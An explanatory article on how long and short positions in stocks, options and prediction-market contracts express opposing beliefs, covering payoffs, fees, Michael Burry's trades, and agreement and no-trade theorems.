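# Long and short positions as a model of opposing beliefs in forecasting

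## How do a long and a short position turn a disagreement into a bet?

In finance, a long position is a holding that gains when the price of an asset rises, and a short position is a holding that gains when the price falls. Most long positions are plain ownership: anyone who has a share in a company is long that share. A short position takes more arranging, since the trader usually has to borrow the asset, sell it, and buy it back later. People take both for all sorts of reasons, but the simplest is that they disagree. One person's belief about what the asset is worth lies above the price and another's lies below it, so one buys, the other sells short, and the next move in the price pays one of them and costs the other. ("Belief" covers both the value someone expects an asset to have and the probability someone gives to an event.)

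Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay according to future events, come closest to a pure bet on a disagreement, and they have grown quickly. Exchanges supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021, and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the commission's notice *Prediction Markets* (2026).

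In such a market, traders who are mistaken may not reliably pay those who are correct, and an onlooker may not be able to tell from the price who is mistaken. Both depend on exactly what each position pays.

### A share at $100

Suppose a share trades at $100 and Alice thinks it is worth more, so she buys one. If the price rises to $130, she can sell for a profit of $30, and if it falls to $80, she is down $20.

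Bob thinks the share is worth less. He doesn't own one, but he can borrow one from his broker and immediately sell it for $100. According to *An Introduction to Short Sales*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the borrowed share may come from the broker's own inventory, another customer's margin account (an account in which the customer can borrow from the broker) or another lender. Later, Bob buys a share at the market price and returns it. He makes $20 if that share costs $80 and loses $30 if it costs $130.

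If the final price is S, Alice makes S − 100 and Bob makes 100 − S. If Alice bought the share that Bob sold, her profit equals his loss. The table adds more extreme prices and a third trader, Carol, who paid $5 for a put option. All figures leave out fees and interest.

| Price at the end | Alice (bought at $100) | Bob (sold short at $100) | Carol (bought a $100 put for $5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$100 | +$100 | +$95 |
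| $80 | −$20 | +$20 | +$15 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $130 | +$30 | −$30 | −$5 |
| $300 | +$200 | −$200 | −$5 |

Alice can lose at most $100 on the share because its price cannot fall below zero, but there is no limit to how much Bob can lose. He would lose $200 if the price rose to $300, and $900 if it rose to $1,000. The most he can gain is $100, if the share becomes worthless. If Alice borrowed some of the $100, she could lose more than her own money, though still no more than $100 on the share itself. In an example from the SEC's *Understanding Margin Accounts*, a buyer puts up $25 and borrows another $25 to buy a $50 stock. When the stock falls to $15, the buyer loses the original $25 and ends up owing the broker $10.

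Because Bob's potential loss has no limit, he has to post security to protect whoever lent him the share. Regulation T, a Federal Reserve rule whose text LegalFix reproduces, sets the margin for an ordinary short sale of stock at 150% of the share's market value, which the broker Interactive Brokers breaks down as the full value of the short position plus another 50%. So the $100 from Bob's sale stays in the account, and he adds $50 of his own. If the share rises to $130, replacing it would take $130 of the $150 in the account, leaving $20 of his $50. He also pays interest on the loan and owes the lender any dividend the company pays in the meantime. If his margin runs short, the broker may close the position at any time, according to *Margin Regulation*, a page from FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body. Bob can therefore lose money even if the share eventually falls.

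Carol also expects a fall but does not want Bob's exposure. She pays a $5 premium for a put option, which gives her the right to sell the share at a fixed price of $100, called the strike, until a set date. If the share is at $80 on the last day, she can buy it at that price, sell it for $100, and make $15 after the premium. If it is at $130, she lets the option lapse and loses the premium, which is the most she can lose.

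The catch is that Carol has made a narrower claim than Bob: the price must fall far enough, and by a certain date. The example in the SEC's *An Introduction to Options* has a stock at $72 and a put with a strike of $70 that costs $2.20 a share, so the buyer breaks even at $67.80. If that stock drifts down to $71 by the last day, the buyer was right about the direction and still loses the whole premium. (The person who sold the put keeps it, having bet in effect that no large fall would come in time.)

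### Counting the longs and the shorts

Most people who hold a share have no short seller like Bob on the other side of their trade. When Alice buys a share, the seller is often just another owner who no longer wants to hold it.

Each short sale adds one long position and one short position, so longs still outnumber shorts by the number of shares the company issued. Suppose the share that Bob borrowed and sold to Alice came from Dana's account. Dana is still long. She gains and loses with the price and receives a payment in place of any dividend, although she may lose her vote while the share is on loan. Alice is long too, so there are now two longs and one short on one share. The new owner can lend the share again, as MFA, an industry body for investment managers, points out. If Erik borrows it from Alice's account and sells it to Farah, then Dana, Alice and Farah are long while Bob and Erik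 are short, all on the same issued share.

Early Retirement Now's *Is a short-interest ratio above 100% really that scary?* (2021) gives the general rule that if short sales amount to x times the shares available for trading, long holdings amount to 1 + x times those shares. The ratio of shorts to longs is then x/(1 + x), which is always below one. Short interest is the number of a company's shares that traders have sold short. At GameStop, a video-game retailer whose stock went through a trading frenzy in January 2021, it reached 109.26% of the company's shares on December 31, 2020, according to Vice's account of an SEC staff report. Even then, nearly two shares were held long for each one sold short. For large non-financial companies, short interest is usually below 2.5%, which means more than 40 shares are held long for each one sold short.

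The extra long also means that gains and losses don't cancel out. If the price rises by $30, Dana, Alice and Farah gain $90 between them while Bob and Erik lose $60. The remaining $30 comes from the rise in the value of the company's one issued share, and no other trader in the stock has lost that amount. So shareholders as a group can make money year after year without anyone losing a bet against them.

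Futures are different because no company issues them in advance. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a set price on a later date. It comes into existence when one person agrees to buy and another agrees to sell, so there are always as many long positions as short ones. The CFTC notes in its reports on traders' positions that total long open interest (the contracts that traders have entered and not yet closed out) always equals total short open interest. Between any two dates, one side gains exactly what the other loses, before costs.

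### A contract at 60 cents

Binary contracts have the same one-to-one structure and a simpler payoff. Each pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on March 15, 2026. One participant buys it from another for 75 cents, 10 inches fall, and the buyer receives $1. The contract's question is resolved as yes or no at settlement, the moment of payment. A share never settles on a stated question and continues to trade.

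Prediction markets usually label the long side "yes" and the short side "no". At a price of 60 cents for "yes", a "no" contract costs about 40 cents, so the two traders together put up the dollar that one of them will collect. If the event happens, the long gains 40 cents from the short. If it doesn't, the short gains 60 cents from the long. Unlike Bob in his short sale, the short doesn't have to borrow anything, and neither trader can lose more than the original stake. When only two candidates can realistically win an election, going long on one is much the same as going short on the other. Crane and Strumpf (2026), for example, sort positions into long Trump and long Harris in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They study the month before the 2024 US presidential election on the exchange Kalshi, where buyers spent $338 million on election contracts.

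Who should take which side? Write q for the price in dollars and p for the probability that a trader gives to the event. A buyer gains 1 − q with probability p and loses q with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain per contract is

p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

For a seller the signs flip, so the expected gain is q − p. A trader should therefore buy if their belief is above the price and sell if it is below. If the two are equal, the trader expects to break even either way.

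If Alice gives the event a 70% chance and Bob gives it 45%, then at a price of 60 cents Alice expects to make 10 cents per contract by buying, and Bob expects to make 15 cents by selling. Their expected gains add up to 25 cents, the difference between their beliefs, at any price between 45 and 70 cents, because a higher price only moves some of the expected gain from Alice to Bob. The contract pays out the same dollar they put in, so the trade creates no extra money. The 25-cent surplus exists only because each of them calculates the expected gain with a different probability.

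Alice's and Bob's actual average profits depend on the event's true probability rather than on their beliefs. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) define expected profit as the size of the position times the amount by which the true probability exceeds the price. If the true probability is 55%, Alice loses 5 cents per contract on average and Bob gains 5. Gu and colleagues also subtract a term for liquidity, because a large order uses up the best offers and must fill the rest at worse prices. A trader who wants 1,000 contracts at 60 cents may pay 61 or 62 for the last few hundred, and the expected profit then depends on the average price paid.

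The rule does not specify how much to stake. A trader who puts the probability at 61% and one who puts it at 95% both buy at 60 cents, but p − q does not determine whether either should buy one contract or a thousand.

### What the exchange and the spread take

Before fees, the gains and losses on the two sides of a binary contract sum to zero. Fees make the sum negative. In a filing with the CFTC, Kalshi gave its general trading fee as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. The simulated trading in *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) still uses that formula. The fee is highest at 50 cents and small near the extremes. For 100 contracts, it is $1.68 at 60 cents and $0.63 at 90 cents. The mean fee across recorded Kalshi trades is roughly 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract, according to *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026).

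Traders do not all pay the same fee. *Makers and Takers*, by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, describes an exchange where makers post offers and wait, while takers accept existing offers. A maker uses a limit order, which is an offer to trade at a stated price or better. A trader who uses a market order, which trades at once at the best price available, is a taker. The fee schedule in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test environment for automated traders, charges makers a quarter of the taker's rate. Under this schedule, if Alice takes Bob's offer of 100 contracts at 60 cents, she pays $1.68 in fees and he pays $0.42. Together they put in $102.10, and one of them will get back $100. The exchange ForecastEx instead includes its charge in the prices, so one "yes" and one "no" always cost $1.01 together, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*.

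Traders also face the spread, the gap between the best price at which they can buy right now and the best price at which they can sell. If those prices are 61 and 59 cents, anyone who buys and immediately sells loses 2 cents before fees. Unlike a fee, the spread stays in the market, because it goes to the makers who posted the offers. It is still a cost to everyone who trades against those makers, and as a group these traders start at a loss.

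Together, the two costs turn the break-even point into a range. At 61 cents the taker's fee is about 1.7 cents, so a buyer who wants to trade at once must believe the probability is above 62.7% to expect a profit. A seller at 59 cents pays about the same fee and must believe it is below 57.3%. People whose beliefs fall between those figures may disagree with the price and with each other but have no reason to accept either offer.

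*Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) tracks 15,134 accounts on Polymarket, another large prediction market, through about 24 hours of five-minute bets on whether bitcoin would go up or down. Takers paid a 1.8% fee and makers paid none. The makers finished $45,300 ahead and the retail traders finished $66,700 behind, a combined loss of $21,400.

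## Are the beliefs behind a long and a short position really mutually exclusive?

A long and a short position in the same contract have exactly opposite payoffs, but the beliefs behind them need not be opposites, and both traders could be right about the world. A position shows only how a trader's belief compares with the price, which leaves out most of the belief.

Ignoring fees and the spread, if a binary contract trades at 60 cents, the break-even rule implies that someone who gives the event a 61% chance buys and someone who gives it 59% sells. Their judgements about the price are mutually exclusive, because the contract can't be worth both more and less than 60 cents. But their wider views are nearly identical. They may have read the same news and expect the same result for the same reasons, and they take opposite sides only because the price falls in the two-point gap between their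 estimates. Someone who gives the event a 95% chance also buys, even though her estimate is 34 points above the first buyer's.

Trading costs would probably keep the 61% buyer and the 59% seller out of the market. But a buyer who puts the probability at 64% and a seller who puts it at 56% could both still expect a profit, and both also think the event will probably happen.

Even the narrow contradiction about the price requires both people to be judging the same payoff on the same date. Often they aren't.

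### Opposite positions without a disagreement

Suppose a share trades at $100. Alice buys it because she expects it to reach $150 in five years, and Bob sells it short because he expects a bad quarter to lower the price to $85. Each could accept the other's forecast. If both forecasts come true, Bob makes $15 this year and Alice makes $50 later. The same can happen with a binary contract if a trader plans to close the position before settlement. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance may still buy at 60 cents because she expects a poll on Friday to push the price to 70 cents.

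Hedgers may trade against their own beliefs. For example, a street fair organiser who will lose $10,000 if it snows heavily might think the chance of that is 15%. A contract that pays $1 in that case costs 20 cents. By the break-even rule she should sell, but she buys 10,000 contracts for $2,000. The payout would cover her loss if it snowed, so she is out $2,000 either way. Without the contracts her average loss would be $1,500, so she pays an extra $500 on average to get rid of the risk. The person who sells to her may also think the chance of heavy snow is 15%.

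A market maker, who offers to buy and sell at the same time, needs even less of an opinion. Suppose a firm offers to buy a contract at 59 cents and to sell it at 61. One customer buys from the firm and another sells to it an hour later, so the firm earns the two-cent spread whether or not the event occurs. The firm was short for that hour because a customer wanted to buy, and it may have had no view on the event beyond thinking that 60 cents was about right.

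Other traders bet that one company's shares will do better than another's. Say a fund buys $100 of shares in one airline and sells short $100 of shares in its rival. If the first airline's shares rise by 30% and the rival's by 10%, the fund gains $30 on one and loses $10 on the other. Someone who owns $100 of the rival's shares gains $10. The fund was short the rival and the owner was long, yet both may have expected the rival's shares to rise.

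### When there are more than two outcomes

When exactly one of three or more outcomes will happen, traders can be on opposite sides in one respect and on the same side in another. Suppose contracts on three candidates cost 50 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 20 cents for C. The prices should add up to $1 because a set of one contract on each candidate is certain to pay $1. If the set cost 95 cents, anyone could buy all three and make 5 cents without an opinion on the election. If it cost $1.05, they could sell all three and make the same profit. Fees and spreads allow small gaps to persist.

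Buying B is therefore a bet against A and C together. The buyer gains 70 cents if B wins and loses 30 cents otherwise. Selling both A and C has the same result, because the seller collects 70 cents, keeps it if B wins, and otherwise pays out $1, for a net loss of 30 cents.

A person who buys B may think that C is underpriced too. Someone who puts the chances of A, B and C at 40%, 37% and 23% thinks the prices of B and C are both too low. She may buy only B because the gap between her estimate and the price is larger there, and she has then bet against C while believing it is worth more than its price. Another trader might buy C for similar reasons. The two have then bet against each other on B and C, though both think A is overpriced.

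Nor does she expect B to win. She thinks B will probably lose, just with a somewhat better chance than 30%.

### Michael Burry's bets against Nvidia and Palantir

Inferring a belief from a position is much harder when only part of the position is visible. Michael Burry is an investor whose bet against subprime mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis was the subject of the book and film *The Big Short*. In November 2025 his fund, Scion Asset Management, disclosed put options worth more than $1 billion on the chipmaker Nvidia and the software company Palantir, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning*. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, called the idea of shorting the two companies crazy and told CNBC that Burry was "actually putting a short on AI".

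The billion dollars was a notional value, which is the number of shares the options cover multiplied by the share price. The Palantir puts covered 5 million shares with a notional value of $912 million, or about $182 a share. Burry replied on X that he had spent $9.2 million, around 1% of that, according to Shanthi M (2025) in *‘Big Short’ Investor Michael Burry Mocks Media Over His Palantir Short Bet*. He had bought 50,000 options, each on 100 shares, at $1.84 a share, which gave him the right to sell at $50 in 2027. The larger figure should have made people suspicious, because a stake of more than $1 billion would have been about seven times the $155 million that Scion managed in March 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in CP24's *Investor Michael Burry of ‘Big Short’ fame deregisters Scion Asset Management* (2025). Burry did not clarify his Nvidia puts, which had a notional value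 of $186.6 million, according to Investing.com's *‘Big Short’ Michael Burry de-registers Scion Asset Management*.

For the Palantir puts to pay anything on their last day, the share would have to fall by about 73% from its end-September price. The puts were so cheap that even a small chance of such a fall could justify buying them. Suppose someone thinks Palantir has a 10% chance of falling to $25 and a 90% chance of rising to $250. The put pays $25 a share if the price falls to $25, so its average payoff is $2.50, more than the $1.84 it costs. The average value of the share is $227.50, well above its price of $182. This person should be willing to buy the put and the share together, because both look cheap on the same set of beliefs.

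We know more in Burry's case because he has written at length about Palantir. In his newsletter post *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, he stood by his criticisms of the company and called it "a short in my book". So Karp was right about the direction of Burry's view, but reading the position as a short on AI in general was less justified. In the same post Burry wrote, "My portfolio is mostly long most of the time", and described buying stocks he thought had fallen too far while buying puts on the stocks most exposed to the current mania. According to Webull, in November 2025 he had summed up part of his portfolio as Palantir puts and shares in Molina Healthcare, a healthcare provider, and likened the combination to "peanut butter and bananas".

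The filing, a quarterly form called a 13F, was also out of date when people read it. It gave holdings at the end of September and, according to *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry fires back*, did not show whether Burry had kept the puts through October. An earlier Scion filing had warned that its puts might be hedges for long positions that it could not report on the form. Rogelberg noticed that the new filing had no such warning, which made a plain bet more likely but not certain.

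Scion made no more filings after that, because it ended its registration with the regulator on November 10, 2025. Information about Burry's trades in 2026 comes mostly from his newsletter and from outlets that relay it. He still held Palantir puts in April 2026, and the Miami Herald later reported that he had halved his short position in the company.

His trades in Nvidia are harder to interpret. In August 2026 he bought call options on it, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price and gain value when the share price rises, while also adding to his short position. Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the calls made up 3.5% to 4% of his portfolio and that he described them as a hedge he would not have bought without his large bets on a fall. Someone who saw only the calls would have wrongly concluded that he expected Nvidia's share price to rise.

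In November he changed his positions several times in under three weeks:

- On November 5 he sold a quarter of his puts on a fund of chip stocks. A week later he doubled his puts on the Nasdaq 100 index, and he also added back the chip-fund puts. He told people who were optimistic about Nvidia to "Get out", according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Behold the Bull-Trap*, who noted that Burry's own account was the only source for the positions.
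- By November 16, after Nvidia's founder Jensen Huang had left as chief executive, Burry was saying that he would not buy the shares however far they fell, as Stenlund (2026) reported in the Swedish outlet Realtid.
- On November 20 he said he had sold half of his Nvidia puts and half of his chip-fund puts, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026).
- By November 24 he had sold 75% of the Nvidia puts, closed the chip-fund puts and bought Nvidia calls "as a hedge", according to JRJ (2026), another Chinese financial site, which relied on an account that tracks his trades.
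- On December 1 Werther (2026), in *Überraschung*, an article for the German magazine Börse Online, reported that he had largely closed his short positions and was now long companies including MercadoLibre and Nvidia. Another German headline was *Michael Burry wechselt die Seiten* (2026), or "Michael Burry switches sides".

Burry may have switched sides, deciding within two weeks that Nvidia was worth more than its price. He may also have sold just to take a profit, since puts become more valuable when prices fall, and an index of chip stocks had dropped by more than 8% on the day he announced the first sales. The calls might have been protection for his remaining puts, as they were in August, and the reports that he was "long" Nvidia might refer to those same calls. These explanations imply different beliefs about the company, and the reported trades fit all of them. The late-November reports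 are also fairly weak evidence, since they come from smaller outlets mostly repeating what Burry had said about himself.

### How closely do portfolios follow beliefs?

Burry is an unusual investor, and ordinary people's holdings may reflect their opinions more simply. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*. Every two months, they surveyed clients of the asset manager Vanguard about the returns they expected from the US stock market, then matched the answers with the clients' accounts. They collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

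Optimists held only slightly more stock. Respondents whose expected return for the next year was one percentage point higher had about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks.

To see how small that is, Giglio and colleagues compared it with a standard model from 1969 by the economist Robert Merton, in which

share in stocks = (expected return − risk-free return) / (γ × variance of returns).

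Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With a standard deviation of 20% a year, the variance is 0.04. If γ is 4, one more percentage point of expected return should raise the share in stocks by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. If γ is 6, the increase is about 4.2 points. Even when investors follow the model perfectly, their holdings alone can't identify their beliefs. Someone with a γ of 4 who expects stocks to beat the risk-free return by 6 points should put 37.5% of their money in stocks, and so should someone with a γ of 2 who expects only 3 points.

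Respondents at the 10th percentile expected the market to lose 1% over the next year, and those at the 90th expected it to gain 10%. That 11-point gap goes with a difference of only about 8 percentage points in the share held in stocks, whereas the model with a γ of 4 implies 69. Even those who expected the market to fall were long stocks, with more than half of their Vanguard money in them on average.

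The link is weak partly because the survey answers are noisy. The survey asked about expected returns in two ways, and when Giglio and colleagues used both to correct for errors, the estimate rose from 0.7 to about 1.2. Much of the remaining weakness seems to come from taxes, inattention, infrequent trading and a lack of confidence. For investors who traded often, logged in at least seven times a month, were extremely confident and held tax-advantaged accounts, the estimate was 3.6. That is close to what the model predicts, though the standard error of 1.3 means the true figure could be much lower or higher.

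Investors whose expectations had changed were about as likely to trade as anyone else, but when they did trade, the change helped explain whether they bought or sold and how much.

The survey covers people who mostly buy and hold and find it hard to sell short through Vanguard, so it doesn't show how closely short sellers' positions match their beliefs. A trader who joins a prediction market to bet on one question is probably more like the attentive, confident group than the average Vanguard client is. But that is a guess about people the survey didn't cover, and prediction markets also attract hedgers and market makers.

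## Why would anyone take the other side of a bet?

Suppose Alice gives an event a 70% chance, and a stranger offers to sell her a contract on it for 60 cents. She should buy according to the break-even rule, but the offer is also evidence against the event, because someone who has found out that it won't happen would be keener to sell than someone who has found out that it will.

How much this matters depends on how likely the stranger is to know the outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he knows it, in which case he sells only if the event won't happen. Otherwise he needs cash and would sell either way. Based on Alice's estimate of 70% for the event, there is a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) that it happens and he offers to sell, and a 30% chance that it doesn't happen and he offers to sell. Given the offer, the chance of the event is 0.56/0.86, or about 65%, and the contract is still worth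 buying. If there is a 50% chance that he knows the outcome, the same calculation gives about 54%, and she should turn him down.

The stranger should be just as suspicious of Alice. If they both reason like this, it isn't obvious why two people would ever bet purely because they know different things. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, they wouldn't.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

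In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they have a common prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A common prior means that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Their probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

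His illustration uses a coin that may be biased. Alice and Bob start out thinking every degree of bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Alice gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Alice's probability is 70% and Bob's is 45%. Then Alice's probability must be 70% in every situation consistent with their common knowledge, so her average over those situations is 70%. Bob's average over the same situations is 45%. But with a common prior, both averages equal the prior probability of the event given that one of those situations holds, which can't be both 70% and 45%.

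Two people can know each other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where the event happens in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or the last two, and Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Alice says 1/2 and Bob says 1/3, and each could have predicted the other's answer. They still disagree because Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice wouldn't have known what he was going to say.

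Alice and Bob stop disagreeing if they tell each other their probabilities. Once Bob has announced 1/3, everyone knows that the state isn't 4. If it were 3, Alice would now lower her probability to zero. When she repeats 1/2, Bob learns that the state is 1 or 2 and raises his own probability to 1/2.

### The no-trade theorem

People who trade don't usually announce their probabilities, but agreeing to a bet reveals something about them. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this can be enough to stop the bet. They make four assumptions:

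- The traders dislike risk, at least slightly.
- They have already made every trade they wanted to make for insurance or because their starting beliefs differed.
- They agree on how to read new clues, meaning how likely each clue would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't.
- When they agree to a trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone involved is willing.

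In Milgrom and Stokey's model, private information gives traders no reason to trade if it arrives after they have made all the bets they want. Unlike Aumann, Milgrom and Stokey don't need the traders to start with the same probability for the event, because the traders have already made any bets based on that difference.

In their example, the chance of an event depends on a number from 1 to 5, and two traders each have a partial clue about it. In the table, the traders are Alice and Bob, and the original probabilities appear as percentages.

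| Number | How likely the number is | Chance of the event | What Alice learns | What Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In an even bet, Alice wins a dollar from Bob if an event happens and pays him a dollar if it doesn't. The event's likelihood depends on a number, which is 3. Alice knows only that the number is 3 or 4, which makes the event 2/3 likely. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes it 2/3 likely that the event won't happen. On the face of it, both should accept the bet.

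Alice might ask what she can learn from Bob's willingness to bet. His clue favours his side if the number is 3, and still favours it slightly (5/9) if the number is 4. He would seem willing in both cases, so she learns nothing and accepts.

The bet fails only once Alice considers when Bob would accept it. If the number were 1, Bob would know it and refuse. So if Alice had learned "1 or 2" and Bob accepted, the number would have to be 2, which gives her only a 25% chance of winning. She would therefore refuse on "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Bob would refuse on "4 or 5", because Alice would never accept at 5, and at 4 the event has a 75% chance of happening.

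Alice's actual clue was "3 or 4". Her advantage came entirely from the possibility that the number was 4, and in that case Bob will refuse. The bet can happen only at 3, where it is a coin toss, so she should decline if she dislikes risk at all or has to pay any fee. Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague named this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

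People with a common prior cannot all expect to gain from a pure bet, given what the price reveals. The gains and losses in such a bet add up to zero, so expected gains calculated from the same prior must also add up to zero. If everyone expected to gain, the total would be more than zero. The economist Jean Tirole published this argument in 1982, and Banerjee (2019) summarises it in *Heterogenous Beliefs and Disagreement in Financial Markets*.

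### Which assumptions fail?

People do trade, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The common prior is the most obvious candidate. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Aumann thought his own theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. But he didn't regard that as conclusive, because each may think the other has made a mistake.

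Open disagreement doesn't prove that people have different priors. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's proof requires two people to share a prior and also to have common knowledge of, among other things, what that prior is and how each of them updates it. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because one of the other conditions fails. For example, Alice may reason well but not be sure that Bob does.

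Different priors can't explain why people keep trading. If Alice and Bob start with different beliefs, they can bet once and then hold their positions until settlement. To trade again they need a new reason, such as reading the same public news differently. Suppose both give a candidate a 50% chance when a poll comes out. Alice thinks a poll like this is twice as likely if the candidate is going to win, so she moves to 67%. Bob thinks the pollster's sample is worthless and stays at 50%. At a price of 58 cents, Alice now wants to buy and Bob wants to sell.

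Overconfidence has a similar effect. Banerjee describes a model in which each trader thinks that his own clue is informative and everyone else's are noise. Suppose ten traders think a share is worth $100, and then each gets an independent private clue that is as reliable as everything they knew before. The clues average $110. Traders who took account of each other's clues would all settle on about $109, because ten such clues are strong evidence, and would have no reason to trade. Traders who trust only their own clue each move their estimate halfway towards it. The price settles at $105, which is too low on average, and they trade because their estimates still differ.

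Banerjee warns that such models need checking against data, because a theory that lets people believe anything can explain almost any pattern of trade.

Some people trade for reasons unrelated to being right. They may need cash, or they may be hedging, like the street fair organiser who knowingly overpaid for protection against snow. This makes it reasonable for others to trade too, because a seller might be one of these people rather than someone with inside knowledge. It was reasonable for Alice to buy from the stranger at 60 cents only because he probably needed cash.

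The trading record alone may not show whether Alice knows something Bob doesn't or just interprets the same facts differently. *Diverse Beliefs* (Brown and Rogers, 2008) shows that a market in which traders have private information can produce the same prices and positions as one in which everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. The two markets match if every trader in the second sees all the private clues from the first but considers everyone else's meaningless. The proof covers only a simplified market with one asset and a limited number of periods.

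### Why prices can't reveal everything

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, prices change when private information arrives even though no one trades. They ask how the information gets into the price if the people who have it don't act on it, but leave the answer to models of how prices form. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they have assumed the problem away, because their traders can already calculate the new price. This criticism seems fair, since real traders usually learn the new price only after somebody has bought or sold.

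Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that nobody would gather information if prices revealed all of it. Suppose a researcher spends $50 to find out that an event trading at 60 cents has a 70% chance of happening. If she can buy 1,000 contracts at that price, she makes $100 on average, or $50 after her costs. If the price jumps to 70 cents as soon as she tries to buy, she loses the $50, and everyone else learns her estimate from the price for free. Nobody would then do the research, but without it the price would contain no information and research would be profitable again, so neither situation can last.

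Grossman and Stiglitz get around this by adding noise. In their model the supply of the asset varies at random, so when the price rises, uninformed traders can't tell whether somebody knows something or the asset has just become scarcer. What they can learn from the price is equivalent to seeing

θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

where θ is what the researchers have found out, x is the supply, and x̄ is its average. The term after the minus sign is the noise. It is larger when traders are more averse to risk (a) or when more about the asset's return remains unpredictable even after research (σ²), and smaller when a larger share of traders (λ) have paid for the research. As more people pay, the price reveals more and their advantage shrinks, until research is worth only what it costs.

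In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, extra noise doesn't make the price less informative in the end, because it makes research more profitable and draws in just enough additional researchers to cancel it out. That result comes from one example with mathematically convenient assumptions, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they couldn't prove their broader conjectures in general. But even without those assumptions, if research costs money, the people who do it must on average be able to trade with others who know less.

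### How long does disagreement last?

Two people whose disagreement never changes need to trade only once, so heavy trading suggests that disagreements are both large and changing. *The Dynamics of Disagreement* (Daniel, Klos and Rottke, 2018) credits this point to Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein, who argued in 2007 that the volume of trade in stock markets is hard to explain otherwise. Volume alone is weak evidence, because people also trade to raise cash or adjust their risks. Trading around company earnings announcements is stronger evidence. Banerjee cites a 1995 study by Kandel and Pearson, who found heavy trading at these times, often with little change in price, and found that some analysts' forecasts moved further apart after the news. If everyone read the news the same way, a public announcement should usually bring their forecasts closer together.

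People also disagree when researchers ask for their views. In the late 1990s Ivo Welch asked financial economists how much more stocks would return than a safe investment over the following year, and the answers ranged from −9.5% to 18%, according to Daniel, Klos and Rottke (2023), in *Optimists, pessimists and stock prices*. In the Vanguard survey, optimists tended to stay optimistic from one wave to the next. One of the three researchers ran a more direct test with economics PhD students, who guessed the number of jellybeans in a jar, saw everyone else's guesses and then guessed again. Most kept their divergent views. It was an informal classroom exercise, but the students had no obvious reason to think they could see the jar better than anyone else.

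To find out how long disagreement lasts, Daniel and colleagues studied US stocks from 1980 to 2020. Each month they picked stocks that had risen or fallen a lot over roughly the past year, on the theory that news big enough to move a price that far also tends to divide investors. They then kept only those that were probably hard to borrow, because institutions held few of the shares and traders had already sold many of them short. This left an average of 49 risers and 36 fallers each month.

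The fee for borrowing a share measured disagreement. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $30 and pessimists think it is worth $20. If almost no shares are available to borrow, the price will be close to $30, and the pessimists will pay up to $10 to borrow a share and sell it short, so the fee reflects the gap between the two groups. In data from August 2004 to June 2020, fees were high when a stock entered the sample and took about five years to come down, for both risers and fallers.

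Fees also depend on how many shares are available to borrow, so they are an inexact measure of disagreement. But Daniel and colleagues found much the same pattern in the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts for stocks that were not hard to borrow. After a sharp increase, the spread took about five years to shrink. Disagreement would probably decline somewhat in any group of stocks chosen because it had just jumped, but a jump that was mostly random error should have disappeared much faster.

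The returns give some idea of who was wrong. Pessimists had trouble selling these stocks short, so the prices mainly reflected the optimists' views. The hard-to-borrow risers trailed the market by 13 percentage points in the first year and by another 42 points over the next four years, so the optimists had been far too hopeful and were slow to change their minds. The fallers trailed by 19 points in the first year but did about as well as the market after that. Short sellers kept paying high fees to bet on further falls, which on average didn't happen.

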